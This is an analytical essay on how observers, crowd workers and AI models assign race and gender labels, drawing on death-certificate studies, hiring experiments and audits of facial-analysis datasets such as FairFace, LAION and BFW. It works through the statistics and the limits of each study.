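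How funeral directors decide which race or ethnicity to record is poorly documented. *Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity*, a study of workplace deaths in North Carolina, mentions skin colour, hair texture, facial features, clothing, tattoos and conversations with the family as cues they may use. Informal discussions with funeral directors there suggested that they record someone as American Indian only if there is an obvious sign of tribal membership.

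The cause of death may also influence the race recorded on a death certificate. Noymer, Penner and Saperstein (2011), in *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates*, used a 1993 survey that asked next of kin for the dead person's race. The relatives' answer differed from the certificate for 1.1% of deaths overall and for 8.8% of people listed as American Indian on the certificate. People who died of cirrhosis were more likely to be recorded as American Indian, and homicide victims as black, even after the researchers accounted for the relatives' answer. The 8.8% figure excludes American Indians whom the funeral director listed as another race, which may help explain why it is lower than the figures in other studies. Relatives may also have supplied the race on the certificate, which would make the two answers agree more often.

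### People whose race changes between interviews

Observers may classify the same person's race differently over time. *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) used a survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly over two decades, with interviewers recording each person's race as white, black or other. The interviewers' classification changed at least once for about a fifth of the people. Changes were more likely after events such as imprisonment or a spell of poverty, and people's own answers shifted in similar ways.

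Ordinary mistakes could produce much of this. If interviewers pick the wrong box at random 1% of the time, someone they visit fifteen times has a 14% chance of at least one wrong entry (1 − 0.99^15). The list also had no Hispanic option, which gave interviewers an obvious reason to alternate between "white" and "other" for the same person.

Random mistakes can even create the link between going to prison and a change in recorded race. Suppose interviewers record 1,000 people as white one year, including 20 by mistake whom nearly everyone sees as black. Because imprisonment rates differ by race, 5% of the 980 (49 people) and 20% of the 20 (4 people) go to prison over the next year. At the next interview, everyone is recorded correctly. The recorded race then changes from white to black for 4 of the 53 people who went to prison, about 8%, compared with 16 of the 947 who did not, about 2%.

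| | People | Entry changes to black | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to prison | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Did not | 947 | 16 | 1.7% |

Prison appears to more than quadruple the chance of a change, even though nobody has changed how they see anyone's race. The finding about cirrhosis and homicide could have the same problem if relatives sometimes answered the survey incorrectly. So neither result proves that events in people's lives change how others see their race. A better test is an experiment in which the researcher controls what the observer sees.

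In *Racial Ambiguity among the Brazilian Population* (2002), Edward Telles compared how interviewers in Brazil classified people with how those people classified themselves, using the categories white, brown and black. The two matched for 79% of people. They matched less often for people with darker skin than for people with light skin, whereas American observers are consistent about both white and black people. Interviewers also tended to assign a whiter category to educated people who called themselves brown. Software trained on the interviewers' answers couldn't fully predict them from faces, because the answers depend partly on education.

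### Changes to the official list

Governments also change the racial categories they use. *Counting Race* (Mandapat, 2025) traces substantial changes in how the US government measures race back to the first census in 1790. In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to use at least four racial categories: white, black, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Asian or Pacific Islander. Hispanic origin was a separate question. A 1997 revision split Asians from Pacific Islanders and let people choose more than one race.

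The census adopted the new rules in 2000, while the authorities that register deaths began to do so in 2003 and took years to finish. To compare the two sets of data, federal statisticians had to reassign multiracial people to single races. Arias and colleagues explain that the statisticians used probabilities from a health survey that had asked multiracial people for their main race. Someone could thus be multiracial in the census but counted under one race in the death statistics, based on a calculation that didn't use the person's appearance or a relative's report.

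In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget merged race and Hispanic origin into one question and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. The older standards had counted people in that category as white. FairFace had treated both Latino and Middle Eastern as races five years earlier, so its labels, which departed from the official list at the time, fit the new one better.

Even a new category with a clear name has uncertain boundaries. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Meguerditchian and colleagues (2026) estimated that the group had between 3.1 and 5.2 million people in 2024, depending on how they counted ancestry, race and language.

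The census may never use the 2024 categories. In September, Wang's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reported on a Trump administration proposal to stop asking about race altogether. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* warns that this would harm Native Americans' rights and funding, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) raises concerns about further cuts to demographic data. The proposal would also remove the self-reports that made it possible to check neighbours' answers. Race would still affect how people treat one another, but researchers would have fewer ways to tell when an observer's answer differed from a person's own.

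These revisions are good evidence that the categories themselves are unstable, though they affect some people far more than others. For example, the 1997 rules gave a new option to someone with a Korean mother and a white father but changed nothing for a man who had always ticked only "black".

### One face, two answers

Experiments can hold the face constant and change something around it, as Jonathan Freeman and colleagues did in *Looking the Part* (2011). They made series of faces that blended gradually from white to black, dressed them in either high-status clothes, such as a business suit, or low-status ones, such as a janitor's overalls, and asked people to choose a race. Participants were more likely to choose black for the same face when it came with low-status clothes, and white when it came with high-status ones. The effect was strongest for the most ambiguous faces.

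In a second experiment, the researchers tracked participants' hand movements as they chose. When participants classified a face in a suit as black, their hands still tended to drift towards the "white" option on the way. Clothing seems to have affected the judgement as people formed it, even when it didn't change their final answer.

This is firmer evidence than the interviewers' records because the researchers assigned the clothes, so differences between the people pictured can't explain the result. But the experiment doesn't show that clothes often determine how people perceive someone's race in daily life. It used artificial faces, many of them designed to be ambiguous, and clothing had only a weak influence when the face was clear.

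Observers' answers also depend on what they know about a person's family and how long they have to think. Destiny Peery and Galen Bodenhausen, in *Black + White = Black* (2008), showed people racially ambiguous faces, some with a profile that mentioned mixed ancestry. Under time pressure, participants who had read about mixed ancestry were more likely to classify the face as black and not white. When they could take their time, the same information made them more likely to describe the person as multiracial. Workers who label thousands of images for small payments may be more like the participants under time pressure.

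Observers also differ among themselves. Feliciano (2016), in *Shades of Race*, had observers classify photographs of people from an online dating site and compared the results with the daters' own answers. When dark-skinned people identified as black and another race, observers overwhelmingly classified them as only black. The proportion of photographs placed in each category varied with the observer's gender and race. The choice of observers could therefore change both estimates of racial inequality that rely on such judgements and the labels in a training set.

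### How employers respond to a face

The category that others assign to a person can matter a great deal even when it is wrong. In *Visibility as Vulnerability*, the economist Taryn Eames (2026) used a field experiment in Germany to try to separate the effect of being known to be transgender from the effect of looking transgender. She sent two fictitious applications to each of 5,011 real job advertisements and counted a reply as positive if the employer offered an interview, asked for more information or asked the applicant to get in touch.

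German job applicants usually enclose a photograph and old reference letters. Assigned Media's *Journal Club* (2026) describes how a researcher used both to study employers' reactions to trans women. She generated women's faces by computer and edited some to look more masculine. To disclose that an applicant was trans, she included a reference letter in a man's name in an application that otherwise used a woman's name. One applicant in each pair was a control, with an unedited face and no sign of a trans history. Some controls had changed from one female name to another, which helped to separate employers' reactions to trans women from their reactions to name changes in general.

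The other applicant in the pair had the disclosure, the masculine face or both. *Hiring bias against transgender women depends on both identity and appearance* (Dolan, 2026) gives the reduction in positive replies, and the group sizes come from Eames's registration of the trial.

| Applicant | Applications | Reduction in positive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, unedited face | 1,594 | about 10% |
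| No disclosure, masculine face | 1,689 | about 10% |
| Disclosure and masculine face | 1,728 | 32% |

The reductions are relative to the control applicants. *We Have Evidence that Passability is the Gateway to Economic Freedom* (The Data Driven Trans Doc, 2026) reports that 47.6% of them got a positive reply, compared with 43.5% of applicants with disclosure alone and 43.0% with a masculine face alone. If two separate 10% penalties combined, the reduction would be about 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), so 32% is much more than expected. Perhaps some employers missed the old name on the letter unless the photograph made them check again, or attributed a masculine face to chance until the letter suggested a reason.

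Assigned Media reports that interview offers alone, a narrower measure, were 13% lower for trans women with an unedited face and 28% lower for those with both signals. It also reports that the penalties nearly disappeared where employers were short of workers.

Employers had no evidence that the women with a masculine face and no disclosure were trans. They may have guessed that they were, disliked women who looked masculine, or found the edited faces less attractive. According to The Data Driven Trans Doc, Eames thinks the penalty for a face that seems not to fit a woman's gender is larger than the penalty for unattractiveness, but a count of replies can't show what an employer was thinking. Under any of these explanations, a non-trans woman with a heavy jaw could face the same penalty.

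*Evaluating Transgender Candidates* (Baum, 2026), an experiment on American voters, varied whether an invented candidate for Congress was trans and, independently, how masculine or feminine the candidate looked. Here too, the two had separate effects on ratings, and respondents rated trans candidates lower than otherwise identical ones.

A dataset that recorded only the applicants' own gender would list all of Eames's applicants as women, so researchers could not use it to find the effect of the edited photographs. An observer's label of "looks masculine" would capture that effect, as long as nobody later treated the label as the applicant's gender.

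## Reviews of papers and datasets: where the labels come from

If a dataset's creators don't say where its labels came from, readers can easily mistake an observer's label for the pictured person's own answer. Several researchers have therefore reviewed the papers on facial classifiers, and the documentation of the image databases used to train them, to find out what the categories mean and who applied them.

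### How 58 papers treated gender

For *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes searched the full archives of seven frequently cited pattern recognition journals and conferences and found 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, dating from 1995 to 2017. Gender recognition was the main subject of 28 of them, and the other 30 used it to test a more general method. Keyes coded each paper for whether it assumed that gender is binary (there are only two genders), immutable (nobody's gender changes) and physiological (physical features determine it).

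| Assumption | 28 papers focused on gender | 30 other papers | All 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Immutable | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Physiological | 82.1% | 40.0% | 60.3% |

Some authors wrote outright that gender classification is a binary problem. Others just described their labels as male and female without mentioning that anything might be missing, and Keyes counted their papers as binary too. Most of the 94.8% are therefore papers that used two labels without comment. The figure is strong evidence of how the software works, because a system with two labels can only give two answers, but weaker evidence of what its designers believe.

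Keyes counted a paper as treating gender as immutable only if something in it suggested that view. Most papers outside the 72.4% didn't discuss the subject, and Keyes didn't take that as acceptance that gender can change. But the remarks that did count could be slight. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a picture their software had tagged as female showed a man in a wig. Keyes took this to mean that they thought a person's gender couldn't change, though they may simply have been right about the photograph. Another paper listed gender, age and race together as "biological traits", from which Keyes inferred that the researchers thought nobody could choose to change them. Both readings are plausible, but a second reader might have coded the papers differently, and Keyes did the coding alone.

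The physiological figure has a similar problem. One of Keyes's examples is a statement that a network is most sensitive to the mouth and the area around the eyes. A researcher with any view of gender could have written that, because it describes the network. The gap between the two groups of papers (82.1% and 40.0%) exists partly because researchers testing a general method had little reason to discuss gender.

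Keyes also read 12 papers in human–computer interaction that used gender recognition as a research tool, mostly to study social networks. None mentioned trans people or described how the software defined gender. One cited the software's average confidence of 95.22% for gender as evidence that the software was reliable, but a confidence score only measures how strongly the software favors one listed option over the others.

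Another of the 12 did compare the software's answers with what people had written about themselves. The researchers searched Twitter profiles for words such as "wife" and "mom", or "husband" and "dad". The software classified 82% of 2,433 users with a female term as female, and 86% of 2,033 users with a male term as male. Some mismatches may have come from the pictures, since a mother's profile photograph might show her son. The check was still better than a confidence score, because it could show that the software's answer was wrong.

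### Seven papers about trans people

*From language to algorithm* (Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira, 2024), a later review, covered 50 papers on gender and face recognition from 2010 to 2020, with two people coding each paper. Seven considered trans people, and only one of those considered non-binary people. The search terms included "transgender" and "non-binary", so seven in 50 may well overstate how common such papers were.

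The reviewers' main criticism is that the seven papers treat being trans as a medical procedure with a beginning and an end. One paper defines a transgender person as someone who undergoes hormone therapy. Most of the seven use the phrase "gender transformation", which the reviewers had not seen in any other English-language discussion of trans people. The usual term is "gender transition".

One of the papers tested gender recognition software on pictures of trans women taken before and after facial feminisation surgery. The software classified 58.6% of the earlier pictures as female, and 93.7% of the later ones. The paper called this an objective improvement in gender recognition. Thieme and colleagues object that this treats software's output as the standard for who is a woman, and puts pressure on trans women to have an operation that most can't afford. The figures also illustrate the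 difference between ascribed and self-identified gender. If the patients were women in both sets of pictures, as the paper's scoring assumes, the error rate fell from 41.4% to 6.3% without a change in anyone's gender.

In another paper, researchers wondered whether someone who isn't trans might take hormones to fool a face recognition system and enter a foreign country. The reviewers call this an imaginary problem and connect it with the stereotype of trans people as deceivers, which people have used to excuse violence against them. They also criticise a search for facial features that stay the same through transition, because they think it implies a "true" gender underneath. This objection seems weaker to the extent that the software was meant to match faces, since matching requires features that don't change, whatever the designers think gender is. The reviewers are also concerned that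 such systems let others connect trans people with their earlier photographs, and this concern applies whether or not the search implies a "true" gender.

The one paper that tried to add a non-binary category used a classifier trained on pictures of celebrities, only 36% of whom called themselves non-binary. The rest used terms such as "genderqueer" or "agender". Thieme and colleagues conclude that the classifier still misgenders everyone in this second group. That is a little harsh, since many people use "non-binary" as an umbrella term. Their objection to the paper's plan to place people on a scale between male and female is stronger, because someone who has no gender isn't halfway between the two.

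The review also suggests that two gender categories persist because researchers reuse datasets to compare their scores with earlier ones, and a system with three genders has no earlier scores for comparison. Of the 48 papers that ran tests, 31 used more than one dataset, often the same few. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of web photographs of mostly famous people, appears in 14 of the 50 papers.

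### What the makers of 92 databases wrote down

Scheuerman and colleagues reviewed the databases behind facial analysis papers. They searched two large computing libraries, narrowed 16,505 results to 277 papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019, and listed the 160 databases those papers mentioned. They excluded video, audio and other non-image databases, along with a few that lacked people or documentation, which left 92 image databases.

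Of the 92 datasets, 34 had no information about race or gender. Another 25 gave only totals, such as the percentage of women, and only one of those 25 cited a source for its categories. The remaining 33 labelled every image with gender, and 15 of them labelled race as well.

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Databases with a label on every image | 15 | 33 |
| Gave a source for the categories | 3 | 2 |
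| Explained how they labelled the images | 6 | 4 |

The figures for race overstate how often databases gave a source for racial labels, because Scheuerman and colleagues counted skin colour as race. Two of the three databases that gave a source, IBM's Diversity in Faces and the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, labelled skin colour or skin type instead of naming races. Only one of the other 13 gave a source.

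The race categories varied widely between datasets. The Radboud Faces Database had two, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M used "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid", which its makers described as all the major races in the world. Gender was nearly always male or female, but PubFig had the labels "male" and "attractive woman" and no label for other women.

MORPH, a collection of photographs from public records, included 33 people whose recorded race was inconsistent. Its makers described in unusual detail how they relabelled them. For some, they chose the race recorded for at least half of the person's pictures. For others, they looked at the pictures and chose a race if the team broadly agreed. They labelled the hardest cases, such as some people of mixed race, "Other". This procedure is reasonable if each person has one correct race and the records contain typing errors.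 But if officials had seen the same person differently on different occasions, the corrected labels hide that.

A missing explanation doesn't make a label wrong, and a database for matching faces may not need race or gender labels. Other researchers may add labels later, though, as happened with gender in Labeled Faces in the Wild, and Scheuerman and colleagues left such additions out of their counts. A review of documents also can't show how a trained system behaves, so researchers have to run the system to find out. Two databases might both list "male" and "female" and cite nothing, yet a network trained on one could rely on jaw shape and a network trained on the other on hair length.

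### One dataset from photograph to label

*Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) is among the best documented of the 92, and its makers were trying to avoid crude categories. They took about a million faces from the same public archive of Flickr photographs that FairFace used. Software found the faces and discarded any that were smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, had less than 30 pixels between the eyes, or were turned too far from the camera.

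The IBM researchers concluded from earlier research that age, gender and skin colour were not enough to describe how faces differ, so they chose ten coding schemes, including distances between points on the face, the symmetry of its two halves, and skin colour. They preferred continuous measurements to named categories and did not draw up a list of races.

Gender remained on the list, and each image's gender label came from two sources. A published computer model estimated gender as a score between 0 and 1, and workers on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight chose between male and female. Merler and colleagues acknowledged that earlier work had used two categories corresponding to biological sex, and that gender can also mean a psychological identity or a social role. Scheuerman and colleagues present the continuous score as an attempt to soften the division between the two categories.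 But a score of 0.5 can't show that a person is neither a man nor a woman, since it might mean that the face looks androgynous, or only that the photograph is blurred.

A computer model also affected FairFace's labels. After the Mechanical Turk workers finished, Kärkkäinen and Joo still considered the labels noisy, so they trained a network on them, ran it over the same photographs, and checked by hand every image where the network and the workers disagreed. This finds careless mistakes efficiently, but it leaves errors that the workers and the network share, because nobody rechecks the images where they agree.

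Having a person check the labels that differ from a network's predictions can also make the labels easier for a network to learn. Suppose the predictions differ from the workers' labels on 200 of 1,000 photographs, and the checker changes half of those labels to match the network. Agreement between the network and the labels rises from 80% to 90%. The dataset has improved if the 100 changes corrected mistakes, but if the faces were borderline and either label was defensible, the changes have only moved the labels closer to the network's predictions.

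*Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, an October 2025 audit of how vision-language models associate people with healthcare jobs, takes its race and gender labels from FairFace. The auditors chose FairFace for its racial balance and its seven race categories. They also merged its nine age groups into three, labeling everyone aged 50 or over "old".

### Labels that models supply

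Human workers cannot label much larger collections. When Girrbach and colleagues annotated LAION-400M in October 2025, they first used models instead of workers to label a smaller set, then used that set to train the classifier that labelled nearly 200 million images of people.

The researchers began by listing related terms and country names for each of seven racial or ethnic categories, then collected images whose captions contained any of them. They took the countries from the United Nations' list of world regions, with changes they describe as subjective. For example, they moved Iran from South Asian to Middle Eastern and added the United States to the list for Black as well as the one for White.

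Girrbach and colleagues then ran three vision-language models on a million cropped images per category. The prompt was a multiple-choice question with an "unclear" option and an instruction to name a race only if sure. They kept a racial label only when all three models' answers matched the category suggested by the caption. This happened for 33.5% of the images collected for the Black category and 2.7% of those collected for the Latino category.

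These percentages depend on the captions as well as on how visible each category is. A caption that mentions Mexico may accompany a picture of a German tourist. The list for Latino also included Jamaica and Haiti, so a picture of a Jamaican man was dropped if the models labeled him Black. The list must account for some of the 97.3% that failed the test.

Unanimous agreement is strong evidence only if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose there are two categories and each of three models is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of images (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³), so when they agree, they are right 98.5% of the time (51.2 ÷ 52.0). If they have all learned the same associations and always give the same answer, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree.

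The three models fall somewhere between these extremes. Girrbach and colleagues chose models with different language components and training data, which should reduce shared errors. But such models generally learn from web images and text, so some of their associations probably overlap. Agreement among the models can show that a picture contains features that several of them associate with a word, though not how the person pictured identifies, as the researchers say. The matching caption adds some independent evidence about the setting.

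The filter also affects how accurate the final classifier appears. On test images that had passed through the same filter, the classifier found 91% of those labelled Latino, and its overall accuracy was 87.3%. The labels from FairFace's network had matched those from its workers on only 24.7% of Latino faces. The two tests used different pictures and networks, which may explain some of the gap, but another cause is surely that the LAION test set contained only the small share of Latino images for which three models and a caption had all given the same label.

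A check against people gives a more modest result. Two annotators labelled 648 images, and the researchers measured agreement between each pair of raters with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For race, kappa was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638 on average between a person and the classifier. If eight answers were equally common, the two people would have agreed on about 70% of images, and a person and the classifier on about 68%. The classifier therefore agreed with a person nearly as well as another person did. Both comparisons showed similar confusions, such as between East Asian and Southeast Asian.

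For gender, the annotators and the classifier never confused male with female. They differed only over images that one of them labeled as unclear or as showing people of both genders, sometimes because the classifier had inferred gender from the clothes of someone who was mostly hidden. This is good evidence that ascribed gender is easy to see in ordinary web pictures, but it doesn't show how often the ascribed gender matched the person's own.

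Girrbach and colleagues write that it is "impossible to create an objectively valid set" of categories, and that theirs mixes skin colour, geography and ethnicity. They used it because earlier datasets, including FairFace, had used similar ones. They wanted to study the stereotypes that models learn, and a label based on stereotypes is appropriate for that purpose. They share the race and gender labels only on request, and forbid their use for surveillance or commercial profiling. They also recommend that future researchers ask people how they identify where possible.

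### The people who apply the labels

Human workers still label many datasets, and *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) notes that they usually assign race from physical characteristics alone. The purpose is often to make a system fairer. For example, a developer checking an image generator for stereotypes needs someone to say which groups its pictures show. *Discipline and Label* (2024) describes this work as a form of social categorisation, in which workers judge people they have never met, who may live in distant societies.

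*How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker, 2025) reports that clients often treat data workers like computers and expect them to label people quickly and objectively. The study found that the workers bring their own biases to the data.

How distant workers are from the people they label may matter as much as how fast they work. Funeral directors on or near tribal land undercounted American Indians less than funeral directors elsewhere did. They were more likely to know the group and could also question the family. Someone who labels faces from another continent has neither advantage, and if a database doesn't record who its workers were, later users can't judge how much this affected the labels.

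## Controlled experiments: what classifiers learn from the labels

The same person might be labelled "White" in one dataset but not in another. Documentation may not reveal this, but researchers can check by training a network on each dataset and having the networks classify the same faces. If the results differ, the people who labelled the training images may have had different ideas of race. Researchers can also test whether a network relies on a particular feature, such as hair, by changing only that feature in a picture and seeing whether the classification changes.

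### Four datasets with the same four races

In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Zaid Khan and Yun Fu compared FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, four datasets that researchers used to test software for racial bias. All four have categories for Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people, under slightly different names. FairFace also has other categories, so Khan and Fu merged its East Asian and Southeast Asian faces and dropped the remaining categories that had no match.

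They rotated and scaled every picture so that the eyes were in the same place. Then they trained a separate network on 80% of each dataset, using ResNet-50, a common design at the time. They tested each network on the other 20% of its own dataset and on the other three datasets.

| Network trained on | People in dataset | Accuracy on BFW | On FairFace | On LAOFIW | On RFW | Average away from home |
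|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 800 | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 11,400 | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Random guessing among four categories would be right about a quarter of the time, so even the lowest figure, 64.1%, means that the datasets' labels largely agree. Khan and Fu accept this and describe a core set of rules that all four datasets share.

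The BFW network's accuracy fell the most when it was tested on other datasets, from 90.3% to 72.2%, while the FairFace network's fell only from 85.7% to 81.0%. BFW contains 20,000 pictures of just 800 people. A network that has trained on some pictures of a person may classify that person's other pictures correctly without having learned much about race. Khan and Fu suggest that repeated faces could explain why the BFW and RFW networks scored so high on their own datasets. If so, part of the BFW network's drop came from an inflated initial score.

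The pictures also varied in difficulty. The network trained on FairFace did slightly better on RFW than on FairFace, and the network trained on LAOFIW did better on both BFW and RFW than on LAOFIW. The three networks trained on other datasets all had their lowest scores on FairFace. A drop in accuracy on a new dataset can therefore mean that its pictures are harder, as well as that its labels follow a different idea of race.

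### How Fleiss' kappa works

Accuracy compares a network with the labels. To compare the networks with one another, Khan and Fu used Fleiss' kappa. Like Cohen's kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, but it allows more than two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose four networks each label four faces as Asian or White.

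| Face | Answers of "Asian" | Answers of "White" | Pairs of networks that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 |
| Fourth | 1 | 3 | 3 of 6 |

Of the 24 pairs, 18 agree, so the observed agreement is 0.75. Half of the 16 answers are "Asian" and half are "White", so two answers picked at random would match with a probability of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.5.

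Now suppose that all four networks call the second face Asian and three of them call the fourth face Asian. The number of agreeing pairs is still 18, but 14 of the 16 answers are now "Asian", so chance agreement rises to 0.875² + 0.125² = 0.78. Kappa falls to −0.14 only because one label has become so common.

### Conflicting rules or too few faces

Two networks may classify the same face differently because they learned different rules from their datasets, or because neither had enough similar faces to learn from. Khan and Fu tried to separate these explanations by splitting each dataset into three parts. They trained a network on each part and measured how well the three agreed on faces from the other datasets. For BFW and RFW, they made sure nobody appeared in more than one part. If a shortage of faces caused the disagreements, networks trained on a third of the data should have agreed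 less.

On average, networks trained on faces from the same dataset agreed more than the four networks that had each trained on a different dataset in full. When they classified FairFace's faces, the average kappa was 0.596 for networks from the same dataset and 0.549 for the mixed group. Networks from the same dataset also agreed more on the other three sets of faces, by between 0.02 and 0.07. The exception was LAOFIW, whose three networks always agreed less than the mixed group did, probably because each had only about 3,300 faces to train on.

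Khan and Fu concluded that the datasets contain conflicting rules for assigning race. Their test makes a shortage of pictures an unlikely explanation for three of the datasets, but it can't rule out a shortage of certain kinds of people. If a dataset has no Ethiopians, none of its three parts has any either, and three networks trained on those parts may well make the same guess because they share the same gap.

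They also checked whether the disagreements were random. BFW and RFW have several pictures of each person, so someone with 25 pictures gets 100 answers from the four networks. If 90 of those answers are "White", the person has a score of 0.9. In every racial category, many people had scores near 1, but a substantial number had low scores because the networks disagreed about picture after picture of them. Bad lighting in the occasional photograph wouldn't make the networks disagree so consistently about particular people.

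### Which faces the networks agree about

Agreement among the four networks also varied with the race on a face's label.

| Label | Kappa on BFW | On FairFace | On LAOFIW | On RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

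The White category has the lowest average because of its results on BFW and FairFace. On LAOFIW it is almost level with the Black category, so the order of the categories depends partly on which dataset the networks classify.

Khan and Fu then collected 298 pictures of people from eight ethnic groups, two groups from each region they associated with a race. They took the pictures from lists of public figures, ethnic festivals, and travel photographers who had noted the ethnicity of their subjects.

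| Ethnic group | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The four networks nearly always agreed about Koreans and Icelanders, and often disagreed about Balochis, who come from the western edge of South Asia. With so few faces, small differences in this table mean little. Assuming chance agreement is one in four, kappa would fall by about 0.1 if three of the 27 Balochi faces went from unanimous answers to an even split. That could reverse the order of Sardinians and Filipinos, but it couldn't close the gap between Balochis and Icelanders.

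The kappa values are a little puzzling. Four networks gave 136 answers for the 34 Koreans. If 135 of those answers had been "Asian", the usual formula would give a kappa of about zero, because chance agreement would also be almost complete. Khan and Fu probably calculated chance agreement in some other way, which they don't describe. With chance agreement fixed at one in four, for example, kappa would be the 0.96 they report if all four networks agreed on 32 faces and three agreed on each of the other two. A fixed value would make the groups comparable. If chance agreement varied from group to group, some of the differences in kappa could come from how common each label was.

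### Stereotypes or borderline faces

Khan and Fu think high agreement between the networks' labels is a sign of stereotyping. They argue that the datasets reflect a narrow idea of who is Black, because the labels agreed far more often for Gambians than for Ethiopians. They suspect that many of the pictures come from the United States, where most people of African descent have ancestors from West or Central Africa. Among people labelled White, the networks' labels were most likely to agree for those with blond hair.

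This may be right, but the networks would also give matching labels for a category if its members really did look more alike, or less like everyone else. Khan and Fu concede that blond hair is uncommon outside northern Europe, which makes it a good clue as well as a stereotype. Balochi faces may fall between the four categories, in which case adding more of them to the training data wouldn't make it obvious which one to choose.

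A better test would add Ethiopian faces labeled "Black" to all four datasets and retrain the networks. If the networks then classified new Ethiopian faces the same way, the original datasets were too narrow. If they still disagreed, the category probably can't be determined from the faces alone. Either way, a dataset with equal numbers of Black, White, Asian and South Asian faces can leave out whole ethnic groups, and software that scores well on it may perform poorly on those groups.

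More recent experiments have found that similar groups are hard to tell apart. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that 19 people correctly identified between 89% and 97% of White, Black and Asian faces but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. The faces were computer-generated, so "correctly" presumably means that the answer matched the race the researchers had requested from the image generator. The participants were no better than software at telling the last three groups apart, which suggests that a better network wouldn't solve the problem.

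Vision-language models also merge neighbouring groups. In the multiple-choice test in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, one model labelled 73% of Southeast Asian faces East Asian, and another, LaViDa-Dream, did so for 84%. LaViDa-Dream also labelled 63% of Latino faces East Asian, which is harder to explain by a vague boundary between the groups. A model's language component can also affect which label it gives. Two models with the same image encoder and fine-tuning data but different language components correctly identified 76.8% and 97.5% of the East Asian faces.

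Within a single dataset, broad racial labels are easy to learn. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) describes a simple classifier that used image features from a vision-language model, DeepSeekVL2, and matched a dataset's four ethnicity labels 95.84% of the time. Nobody in the test pictures had appeared in the training pictures, so the classifier couldn't rely on recognising the same people, as the BFW network may have done. This is strong evidence that the labels correspond to something visible, but it doesn't show whether another dataset's labellers would have divided people into the same groups.

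### Skin tone, hair and make-up

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial gender classifiers made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with other people. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) investigated which visible feature was responsible. They assembled a similar test set of 1,204 portraits of politicians from three African and three European countries.

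The researchers first changed only the skin. Light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue, so they could lighten or darken a face by shifting the brightness of its skin pixels. They also tried a slower method that gave more realistic pictures. IBM's Watson service then scored each picture from 0 (female) to 1 (male), with 0.5 as the dividing line.

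Lightening the skin with the simple method changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of the dark-skinned women. Of 212 such women, the software classified five correctly only after lightening with the simple method, and nine with the more realistic method. Darkening the skin of the 296 light-skinned women led to no new mistakes with the simple method and two with the more realistic one.

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. That fairly describes the average score, but the software had originally misclassified only about 33 dark-skinned women, so nine corrections would be about a quarter of the errors. Skin tone probably made some difference for borderline faces, but it can't account for most of the mistakes.

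Hair length looked more promising, since 29 of the 33 misclassified women had short hair.

| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |
| Accuracy, short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy, long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 80% for dark-skinned women and 95% for light-skinned women. If 46% of the dark-skinned women had short hair instead of 72%, accuracy for them would rise to roughly 84% (0.46 × 75 + 0.54 × 92), which would still leave most of the gap.

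The researchers next trained new classifiers on faces cropped tightly to remove the hair, and the gap persisted. One classifier was right for 66.3% of dark-skinned women, 80.6% of light-skinned women and more than 90% of men in both groups. Hair therefore can't be the only cause. But a classifier trained without hair must learn to use something else, so ordinary classifiers may still use it.

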